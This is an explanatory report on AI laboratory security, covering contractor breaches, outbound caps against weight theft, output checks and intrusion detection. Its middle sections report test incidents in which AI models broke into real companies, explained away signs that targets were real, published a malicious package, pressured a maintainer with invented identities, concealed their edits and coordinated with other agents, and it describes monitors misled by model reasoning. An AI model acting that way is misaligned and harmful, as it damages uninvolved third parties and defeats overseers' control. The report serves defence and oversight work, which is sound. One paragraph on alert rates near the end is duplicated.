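
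Teams keep old credentials because they fear the breakage that expiry can cause. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys because of an outage. It later automated the process, which is the right approach because a team that replaces keys every week quickly finds out when something depends on an old one. An alert about the age of each key is a good first step, since it can't cause an outage.

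#### One-way monitoring

A dashboard doesn't need to log in to the machines it monitors if they send it their readings. The deployment service in the ten-system example could report its health this way.

A laboratory can enforce one-way data flow with network rules or a data diode, which has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No data can travel back through the diode, whatever software an intruder controls. But the receiving side can't request a lost reading again, and engineers must restart machines some other way.

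One-way monitoring protects the machines but not the data they send. It wouldn't have helped DeepSeek, whose logs were open to the public after they arrived. The link also carries data out of the most sensitive part of the network, so the laboratory has to limit what the link can carry.

#### Separate networks for building equipment

The US standards agency NIST publishes a guide, SP 800-82, to securing computers that control physical equipment. It recommends keeping them on a separate network from office computers, with few and closely controlled connections between the two. IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial equipment, divides a site into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs. The permitted connections between zones are called conduits. (IEC 62443 also has security levels numbered SL1 to SL4, which are unrelated to RAND's.)

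A laboratory might put its cooling controllers, cameras, server controllers and model weights in four separate zones. The cooling system needs temperature readings from the servers, so a conduit would carry those readings to it and block everything else. The zone with the server controllers needs as much protection as the servers themselves, and only a few administrators' machines should be able to reach it.

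S-RM gives similar advice after the Akira case. If the camera had been on a network that couldn't reach the servers, the criminals couldn't have used it to encrypt the files. S-RM also recommends switching such devices off when nobody needs them and monitoring their traffic, which is often the only way to watch a machine that can't run security software. Switching off is practical for a meeting-room webcam but not for the cooling system.

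Separation also needs testing, as the casino's fish tank suggests. Someone has to try to connect from the camera network to the servers, confirm that the attempt fails, and repeat the test after each change to the network. After two years of repairs, Microsoft similarly concluded that such protections last only if a company checks them continuously instead of auditing them occasionally.

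## Contractors, vendors and outside testers

A company that hires an outside firm often gives it a login, a copy of some data or, if the company is an AI laboratory, a model to test. The outside firm then has to protect what it has received, usually with a smaller security team than its client has. The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target is the standard example.

### Target's refrigeration contractor

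The thieves who breached Target in 2013 got in with a contractor's login, not through Target's cooling equipment. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which Senate Commerce Committee staff compiled from press reports and outside analyses, identifies the contractor as Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration company in Pennsylvania. Fazio used the login for billing, submitting contracts and managing projects. The thieves stole it, apparently by sending Fazio an infected email at least two months before the breach.

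Fazio's anti-malware software was a free program for home users that did not scan files as they arrived. Target could have made up for this by requiring two-factor authentication, but a former Target manager said the company rarely required it of low-level contractors.

The thieves reportedly got into Target's network on 12 November 2013. It isn't clear how they moved from a billing system to the tills, though a former member of Target's security team thought the contractors' portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. By 30 November they had installed malware on most of the tills in Target's US stores, and on 2 December they began sending the stolen data out.

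One of Target's security tools raised an urgent alert each time the thieves installed or updated the program that moved data out of the network. The security team did not react, and it had not allowed the tool to delete such programs automatically. Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December, which makes the dwell time 30 days. The thieves took the details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. Target had passed the card industry's security certification in September.

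An AI laboratory can't supervise how every contractor runs its computers, but it can instead require a second proof of identity for every outside login, however minor, and keep the billing portal on a network with no route to important systems.

### Suppliers with a laboratory's data or keys

A supplier can also lose a laboratory's information without anyone breaking into the laboratory's own network. This happened to OpenAI in November 2025 through Mixpanel, an analytics company that tracked how developers used the website for OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to its models). Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 8 November and blamed a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025).

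All Things How's *OpenAI severs Mixpanel over breach that exposed API user data* reports that Mixpanel shared the affected data with OpenAI on 25 November, 17 days after detecting the intrusion. OpenAI told the public the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. The data consisted of account details and usage statistics. The intruders got no chats, passwords or API keys, according to a copy of OpenAI's notice on the news site OODA Loop. In December, OpenAI corrected *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) to add that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, such as people who sent requests to its help centre.

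This was a mild incident. As with the list of names that an intruder took from Okta, the main danger is that someone could use the data to write a convincing phishing message. Dropping Mixpanel protects OpenAI from future breaches there but doesn't recover the data already taken. Sending Mixpanel less data would have helped more, since an analytics company can count clicks without knowing who made them.

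A laboratory can also be exposed through its suppliers' own suppliers. The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 harmed the data contractor Mercor, so a laboratory that had never installed LiteLLM could still be affected if it had hired Mercor. A data contractor does not need model weights, but it may well hold the tasks and instructions a laboratory uses to train its next model, and a rival could learn a good deal from those.

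Some contractors get access to the models themselves. In 2026, contractors reportedly had a key to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They could use the model but did not have its weights, though people sometimes call such incidents model theft.

A person with a key sends requests to the developer's computers and gets answers. The developer can record the requests, refuse some of them and cancel the key, but it has none of these controls over a person who has the weights. Unauthorised use of a key can still do harm, particularly if the model is good at hacking, and someone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation. The access ends when the developer cancels the key, so the two weeks matter a great deal. A key that expired daily and worked only from the contractor's offices would have been much less useful to an unauthorised user.

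### Anthropic's models at an outside tester

Unlike most vendors, outside testers receive a laboratory's most capable models, often before release and with some safeguards switched off. Their job is to find out what the models can attack.

Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests models for several leading laboratories. Its paper *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations across several models before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. In one exercise, the model plays a malicious employee at a medium-sized company and tries to extract data from the company's main database.

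All three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026 happened in Irregular's exercises. Anthropic found them in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. In each of the six, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and did not tell them where they could and could not look for the flag.

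A misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. If so, the problem probably came more from the organisations' different ideas of the correct setting than from a configuration error. The models did not break out of anything, and Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point.

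Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering records for METR. It dated from January 2026, and the first review had missed it because the AI agents doing the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. (A transcript is the record of what a model wrote and did during a run.) Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs:

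| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model got into | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | A third party's machine, including one person's details | Took the machine for part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | A company's credentials and customer records | Recognised the company as real and carried on |
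| Mythos 5 | It found credentials that led to the real internet | A security company's database | Explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | One company's systems | Eventually stopped |

The models mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, yet the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic itself took about three months to detect the earliest of the first three incidents and about seven months to detect the one in January.

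The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic's secrets but not the companies the machines could reach through the open connection. A laboratory that maps only the routes to its weights would rate such a test environment as harmless.

Models from other laboratories also got out through Irregular. Meta confirmed one incident to Fortune (2026). OpenAI reported that a model had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials it found in public. A fault at one supplier therefore led to incidents involving models from four laboratories.

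Irregular attributes the affair to a single test scenario with an unlucky company name that its background check missed. This explains the Opus 4.7 runs but not all of Anthropic's incidents, because each of the first three involved a different fictional scenario. The incidents all involved the open connection, which better names would not have closed.

Irregular says this happens in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a tester could read a large sample of transcripts and find nothing wrong.

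### Whether the models knew their targets were real

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real companies because they believed the companies were part of the simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gave a similar explanation, that the test environment had accidentally provided false information "and the model believed it." By then Anthropic had come to doubt that the models believed this. In its September assessment, it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

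Opus 4.7 is the simplest case because it wrote plainly that it had found a real company. But it assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. It then downloaded user records and deleted an account. Anthropic later replayed the run, stopping at various points to question the model. In 75 percent of its answers, the model said it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover them.

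Mythos 5 behaved worst. It set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI so that its fictional target would install it. Publishing required an email account, so it looked for a phone number to get one and tried to obtain money to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email service and published the package, which stayed up for just under an hour. Fifteen real systems, apparently security companies' scanners, installed it. One of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into its owner's database.

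Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was on a simulated internet and never seriously reconsidered. To find out whether the evidence against this was too weak to recognise, Anthropic showed each piece on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly done so for about 1 percent. When Anthropic replayed the run with stronger evidence, the model admitted more often that the internet might be real but was about as likely to continue. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route.

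Anthropic replayed the internal research model many times from the moment it had recognised a real company, letting it take up to ten more actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5 percent of the attempts. In July it had seemed encouraging that this model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to, but the replays make that less reassuring. Google also reports that Gemini stopped once it realised it had reached real companies, but a few such stops are weak evidence of what a model will do next time.

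Irregular argues that the incident involving the real company shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, since the site lacked several common protections. That argument is fair about hacking skill but less convincing about behaviour, because the models responded quite differently to the same kinds of clues.

Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these results may not hold on the real internet. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. However, the company has signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

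### The UK AI Security Institute's open test

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had deliberately given the models internet access. The institute wanted to measure what they could do with a human attacker's resources, so it let them download whatever tools they needed. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as testers commonly do.

The AI Security Institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It counted 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate is far higher than Irregular's, but the two are hard to compare because Irregular's figure covers many other exercises and models.

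In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Testers who run models from competing companies side by side should probably assume that the models can help one another.

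The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour. The activity had gone undetected for three days, much less than the months at Irregular. However, the alert came from general security monitoring, and the institute was not monitoring the test itself. The institute found no evidence of harm to anyone outside, but it admits that in several cases this depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

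The institute attributes the misbehavior partly to the difficulty of the exercise and to mistakes in some of the prompts, which made agents think that they could not solve it within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed. The institute says the lack of instructions about the internet may also have contributed, although according to OpenAI the prompts named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not.

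### Rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to accept a set of practices, and the tests resumed under those practices. Anthropic published the practices on 31 August and also applies them to its own tests.

By default, a test must now run in a sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. This check would very probably have prevented all four incidents at Irregular. It might not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because they found flaws in a package server that looked safe. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to have the model try to escape before the evaluation, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.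 Testers are to supervise this attempt closely and ideally run it inside a second sandbox.

Testers must also confirm that each exercise has a solution. At least three of the four incidents at Irregular began when a model couldn't reach its intended target and looked for another. Checking once at the start isn't enough, because a target can fail partway through, as the research model's did after 24 hours.

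Giving the model a way to end a broken exercise also helps, and testing that it works takes a few minutes. When Anthropic replayed that run with a command for doing this without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had such a command, but it didn't work, and the model tried to give up eight times before the run ended.

Every prompt must include an instruction stating which targets and actions are allowed. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it still applies if somebody leaves a connection open. The claim that the model has no access would then be false, and it would give the model a reason to think that anything it can reach must be simulated.

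Anthropic's replays support this rule but also show its limits. Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's site in about 69 percent of replays. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23 percent, nearly all of it harmless reading, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. With Mythos 5, a reminder of the rules stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The original run had more than 1,800 actions, so one sentence at the top of the prompt isn't enough on its own.

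The last rule is that a program must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the run if the model leaves the permitted area. Irregular points out that this is difficult in a hacking test, because ordinary security tools flag most of what the model is supposed to do. Giving the monitor a list of permitted targets makes this easier, since it only has to check whether a target is on the list.

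A monitor can fail if it relies on the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because it also accepted the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, though they had the advantage of being introduced after the incident.

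Contracts can also set how quickly each side must report a problem. Irregular learned of its fault from Anthropic on 27 July and told OpenAI two days later. The AI Security Institute stopped its test on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements require notice of incidents that start at a vendor, including vendors they have no direct contract with. It also warns against relying on stored logs that nobody checks.

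### The price of stricter terms

Attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate how much a model could help them. Irregular, which makes this argument, has a commercial interest in it, but an unrealistic test can mislead. If a laboratory concludes from a sealed test that a model is a poor hacker, it may release the model with weak safeguards and put far more people at risk than a test with internet access would have.

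Testers can recover some of the lost realism. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access mainly so they could fetch tools, and testers can load many of those tools in advance. The institute now plans to allow only particular connections, which takes more work than blocking all access but keeps more of the realism. However, a convincing imitation of the internet could make models too ready to believe they are in a simulation, a problem Anthropic suspects arises when models spend much of their training in simulated environments.

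Following the rules also takes time. Anthropic wants testers to search the sandbox for weaknesses at length before they begin testing the model, which is hard to fit into a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Laboratories decide when to release their models, so they could give testers longer. If they don't, testers won't have time to both check the sandbox and test the model properly.

Testers' independence is harder to protect. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes the scrutiny Irregular faced, and a small tester could reasonably decide that such work is no longer worth the risk. OpenAI is reviewing how it handles testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. A laboratory has an interest in being tested lightly, and the ability to refuse those requests gives it some control over how hard the tests are.

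The companies that the models broke into never agreed to take part, and their interests should count for more than a tester's convenience. A sealed sandbox seems the right default for routine tests. For the few that need the internet, the AI Security Institute's new policy of requiring its staff to justify access each time is sensible. A government body can also refuse a laboratory's terms more easily than a start-up that depends on the laboratory for business. Anthropic may allow tests with internet access if it and the tester can show that they would reliably detect and halt a model that goes out of bounds.

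## Limiting what can leave the network

An outbound control is a rule or device that limits what may leave a network and where it may go. A test sandbox with no internet connection is a simple example. Laboratories also need outbound controls on the much larger networks that hold their model weights, but they can't cut every connection there because the models have to answer customers. These controls can still stop a theft after the thief has got past every login.

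### From a default block to a one-way link

The simplest limit is to block all outgoing traffic by default, so that a machine can't contact anything outside the network unless somebody has written a rule allowing it. This is harder to run than allowing everything except known bad sites, but it fails more safely, because a machine that staff forget about stays cut off.

Before blocking connections, staff have to find out which ones their work needs. The US National Security Agency's *Network and Environment Pillar* gives the example of an organisation that maps its traffic, finds several connections that nobody had approved, and then writes rules that let only approved users, devices and services connect.

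The exceptions to the block are a list of approved destinations, but an approved destination may pass traffic on, as OpenAI's package server did for its test agents. Ordinary websites can do the same. In May 2026, OpenAI let agents on an unrelated task browse through a filtered web service, and the agents used a program they had set up on Hugging Face to reach other sites. Whoever approves a destination therefore has to check what it can reach.

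A volume cap limits how much data may leave in a given time, wherever it is going. If software enforces the cap, an intruder who takes over that software can lift it, so the stricter designs put the limit in hardware. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early argument for this approach, published in 2024, suggests outgoing cables that are physically incapable of carrying the weights quickly, even if all the monitoring fails. It also suggests one-way cables for incoming data. A data diode would do this job by letting training data in and nothing out, but it can't be used to serve customers because the model's answers have to leave the network.

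The strictest option is an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for the whole network on which a laboratory develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. Systems that work directly with the weights would sit inside that network in "weight enclaves", each at a single site and with a hardware limit on what may leave it. This limit, covered in the part of the standard called *Prevent Exfiltration*, is meant to hold even if an intruder bypasses every other measure. The standard is a first draft aimed at 2028 or 2029, so it describes protections that laboratories might build in the future.

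### The time it takes to copy a model

A short formula shows how much a cap helps:

**time to copy = file size ÷ permitted rate**

A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers), each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, a second, so it can copy the whole model out in about 27 minutes. A cap of 50 gigabytes a day on outgoing data would raise that to 40 days.

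But a thief could shrink the file first. Storing each number in half a byte would make the copy less precise but only a quarter as large, so sending it out would take 10 days. Developers often shrink models this way to make them cheaper to run.

A thief may be able to compress a model further than a developer would. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that a company needs a compressed model to run quickly, whereas a thief can accept a copy that takes a lot of work to restore. It concludes that thefts that would once have taken months may be feasible in days. The last row of the table shows the effect of compressing the weights to a twentieth of their original size.

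| Size of the copy | 10-gigabit link, no cap | 50 gigabytes a day | 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes (full size) | 27 minutes | 40 days | 200 days |
| 500 gigabytes (a quarter) | 7 minutes | 10 days | 50 days |
| 100 gigabytes (a twentieth) | 80 seconds | 2 days | 10 days |

A laboratory should therefore base its cap on the size of the smallest copy that would still be useful, rather than the size of the file it stores. Nobody knows that copy's exact size, and it will shrink as compression improves, so the cap needs a generous margin. The cap also has to cover the site's total outgoing traffic, because a limit on each server would achieve little if thousands of servers could each send a small share of the weights at once.

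Even a well-chosen cap only delays a theft. It protects the weights only if the laboratory can detect a thief and cut them off before the smallest useful copy has left. Microsoft took about seven weeks to notice the hackers who got in through its old test account. A laboratory that slow would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 10 gigabytes a day to protect the 500-gigabyte copy. If it could reliably catch a thief within a week, a limit of 50 gigabytes a day would be enough.

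### How low a cap can go

A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the amount customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 post by a researcher working on this problem, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size. On those figures, a cap high enough for customers would delay a thief by only about a day. Both figures are rough. A commenter put them each at between 1 and 10 terabytes per data centre, which leaves the ratio much the same.

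A good objection in the same discussion was that a thief who used the entire allowance would leave no capacity for customers, and somebody would surely notice if every request failed for a day. The post's author agreed. In practice, a thief can use only the spare capacity that the laboratory keeps for busy hours, plus whatever they can hide in normal traffic.

A laboratory can lower the cap by sending less data. Redwood Research proposed compressing a model's answers before they leave the guarded network and restoring them on the other side. In the 2026 post's experiments, the best method that kept the text intact reduced chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size, which would extend the one day to about ten.

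The researchers also tried a more radical method, in which a small model outside the guarded network attempts a problem and then revises its answer using ten yes-or-no answers from the large model inside. Only those ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the network. This closed 23 to 72 percent of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. The post concludes that the method isn't ready for real use.

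Some data never needs to leave the network. Thiergart and colleagues' standard suggests removing a model's written reasoning from its responses and combining results inside the enclave before sending them out. Redwood Research suggests giving researchers who use the model heavily a workspace next to it, with its own outbound limit.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood proposal, gave it about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance of being a useful line of defence. Greenblatt isn't a security expert and stressed that the key numbers are private. The more ambitious hope in 2024 was that a laboratory might send out less data over a model's whole life than the model contains. If a popular service now sends out that much data in a day, that hope looks unrealistic for public models. It is more plausible for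 models used only internally.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of its own safety and security rules. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. The company's security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to eventually set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise broken in thoroughly would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed.

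Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls this measure more experimental than many of the 100-plus other new controls. The company found that setting limits had an immediate benefit because it forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems. The report gives no rates, so outsiders can't put Anthropic's cap into the formula. It also excludes some attackers from ASL-3's scope, including states that specifically target the company and insiders who can get access to systems that process weights.

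By August 2026 Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Its test environments were weaker, and the company admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence there, the configuration of the environment. When it searched recent internal tests, it found that its models had made use of several badly configured sandboxes, though none of these cases led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

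OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct connection in July 2026, so the company has since also been trying to close indirect routes. It is restricting its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations, and isolating, limiting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. High-risk work may have no direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies saved copies of web pages to tasks that need them.

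OpenAI also now runs high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox should still be unable to leave the cluster. The second layer adds much protection only if the same mistake can't disable both, so OpenAI is adding controls to stop agents and compromised services from changing their own network limits. It also monitors approved connections for unusual volumes of data.

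This design fits what went wrong in July, but the only public description of the design is OpenAI's own, and parts of it were unfinished when the company wrote its report. The two companies also began with different dangers in mind. Anthropic's 2025 limits restricted how much data could leave, which matters most for stolen weights, while OpenAI's changes mostly restrict which destinations can be reached, which matters more for agents.

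### Checking that a model's answers are genuine

Answers to customers have to leave the network, so an intruder who controlled the server producing them could try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed an early defense, in which a language model flags output to which it assigns a low probability. If only 100 megabytes of flagged text could leave each day, 2 terabytes of weights would take 20,000 days to send that way. The limit would not slow the theft of weights hidden in text with a high enough probability to avoid being flagged.

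More recent work checks whether the text is what the model should have produced. A second, trusted server repeats a customer's request and compares the results. Models choose their words partly at random, but the second server can use the same random numbers, so a genuine answer should match almost exactly.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested this on open-weight models in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). With a 30-billion-parameter model, they cut the information that a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the original amount, which they estimate would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. The check also finds ordinary bugs, which gives a laboratory another reason to use it. It does not help if the model itself is meant to reveal its weights, because the second server would then produce the same answer.

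The match is never quite perfect, because tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic can change a word. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of honest responses, depending on the model. When they turned the earlier method into a simple alarm, it went off on nearly every stream of honest traffic. (Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time, so this was not quite the use they had described.)

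Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence over many responses, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent. In tests on four models, their method caught every simulated theft by a less informed attacker, typically within 6 to 14 responses, with no false alarms. It missed some slower leaks by a better-informed attacker over 250 responses. The 1 percent limit holds only while customers' requests resemble the ones used to set up the alarm.

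These results are promising, but the largest model in either study had about 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion in the example. Neither study reports using the check on a live commercial service. For now it seems best to treat the check as a way to make a volume cap more effective, since it reduces how much of the permitted traffic a thief can use.

### Short messages and research ideas

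Volume limits do almost nothing against an agent that is breaking into another company's computers with short commands. If each message is a kilobyte, a cap of 50 gigabytes a day allows 50 million of them. Containing agents depends on restricting which destinations they can connect to.

Passwords and keys are also small, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that the leaks they missed could carry small secrets even if those leaks were too slow for weights. An intruder might also secretly run the model on the laboratory's own machines instead of stealing the weights. Redwood Research considers this much less bad than theft but still a serious problem. A network cap can't stop someone from walking out with 2 terabytes on a drive, so the data centre has to search people as they leave.

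Research ideas are even harder to contain. Linwei Ding's documents ran to more than 2,000 pages but would have used very little of a 50-gigabyte daily allowance. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a separate RAND report on this problem (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable because their gains compound. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months.

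The report lists 44 ways an attacker might get hold of such insights, in nine categories, compared with 38 for weights. Many of the 44 do not involve networks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some insights away. The experts they consulted rated human spying, and weaknesses in a laboratory's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

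The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing research so that few people know all of it. The proposal sets out five levels of protection for insights, separate from the five for weights. A laboratory might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights. For insights, level 4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, and level 5 bans remote work on the protected insights and provides for living quarters on site.

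### The cost to researchers

Researchers constantly need software packages, datasets and web pages from outside the network. OpenAI's new rules require case-by-case approval for research that needs live web pages. A laboratory can reduce delays by keeping internal copies of popular packages and datasets, but new research tends to need something the laboratory hasn't copied yet.

Incoming data is also a risk, because someone may have planted material in it to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it passes an automated check and a human review. They concede that no existing method reliably catches a sophisticated attack, so researchers would have to wait for checks that might still miss one.

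A cap also slows legitimate transfers. Sending the 2-terabyte model to another site would take the same 40 days, so the SL5 standard has staff carry large transfers on encrypted drives. That works for an occasional copy, but training one model across several sites requires constant exchanges of data and may be impossible under a cap. The standard lists this among its open questions and suggests exchanging drives once a day, an idea it calls speculative.

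In RAND's study of expert insights, participants largely agreed on how expensive security measures of this kind would be, and most accepted that the danger was real, but they disagreed about whether the measures were worth the expense. For outbound controls, that probably depends on the network. Blocking outbound traffic by default, with a short list of allowed destinations, seems worthwhile on any network that holds weights or runs agents. An air gap is much harder to justify unless the laboratory has a model that a capable state would prioritize stealing.

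Blocking internet access can also affect how agents behave. OpenAI found that its models were particularly likely to probe their surroundings when an expected tool or connection was missing, as in the impossible spreadsheet task of May 2026. A laboratory that cuts off a network agents work on also has to find the tasks this makes impossible and repair or remove them.

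## Detecting an intrusion and shutting it down

A cap on outgoing data helps only if the laboratory notices the intruder in time, and most organisations are slow at this.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. The figures come from Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks across more than 16 industries. They leave out organisations that dealt with a breach on their own and those that never discovered one.

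The 14-day figure is probably too optimistic for a laboratory worried about theft of its weights, because it includes victims who found out quickly when criminals demanded a ransom. Attackers announced themselves in 44 percent of ransomware cases. Across all cases, victims found the first evidence themselves 52 percent of the time, and an outsider told them 34 percent of the time.

A spy copying weights has no reason to reveal the intrusion, so 122 days is the better planning figure for how long it might go undetected. In that time, a thief could take the 500-gigabyte copy in the earlier example by sending about 4 gigabytes a day. A busy public service could hardly work under a cap on outgoing data that low, so the laboratory has to detect intrusions sooner.

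### Signals in supporting systems

Supporting systems are easier to watch than people, because most of them have one narrow job and do it the same way every day.

**Unusual use of a credential.** On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert because accounts connected with its package server were making odd requests about identities and permissions, which a server that distributes software seldom has reason to make. Mandiant recommends comparing each account's behaviour with its normal pattern, because attackers change their programs and addresses too quickly for lists of known bad ones to keep up.

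A machine that contacts another it has never needed before, or tries many in a row, may be a sign of an intrusion. If the laboratory has a map of which systems may connect to which, it can treat any connection missing from the map as suspicious. Mandiant advises collecting logs from routers and similar equipment as well as from ordinary computers, and raising an alert when any machine unexpectedly stops sending them.

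**New administrator accounts** are rare, so a laboratory can check each one against a list of approved requests and call someone if there is no match. OpenAI's agents created two on the package server on the evening of 26 June, but responders did not notice an unauthorised account until nine days later, while repairing the server.

A **decoy** is a file or credential that looks valuable but that nobody has a legitimate reason to open or use, so any attempt to do so is worth investigating. It might be a password in the secrets manager that opens nothing, or a file named as if it held a model's weights. OpenAI is adding decoys, which it calls "deception-based tripwires", to its research systems.

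Decoys work well against an intruder who searches widely. When agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager in July, a decoy among them could have shown responders at once how far the agents had got. But a decoy gives no warning of an intruder who never comes across it. Backup programs and security scanners also open nearly everything, so the laboratory has to list the tools that can open a decoy without triggering the alarm, or they will cause false alarms every night.

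### Why staff dismiss real alerts

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 tests a day and an agent crosses a boundary in one of them, a slightly higher rate than Irregular reports for its advanced simulations. A detector that catches 95 percent of real crossings and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless runs would raise about 50 false alarms a day and at most one real one.

Suppose one of the 10,000 runs a monitor checks each day involves an intrusion. If the monitor catches 95 percent of intrusions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other runs, it will produce on average 0.95 real alerts and about 50 false ones a day, so fewer than 2 percent of its alerts will be real. If each alert takes half an hour to check, the laboratory will need about 25 hours of work a day to check them all.

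Even a detector that caught 99 percent of real cases would still produce 50 false alerts a day. For half of all alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5 percent to about 0.01 percent.

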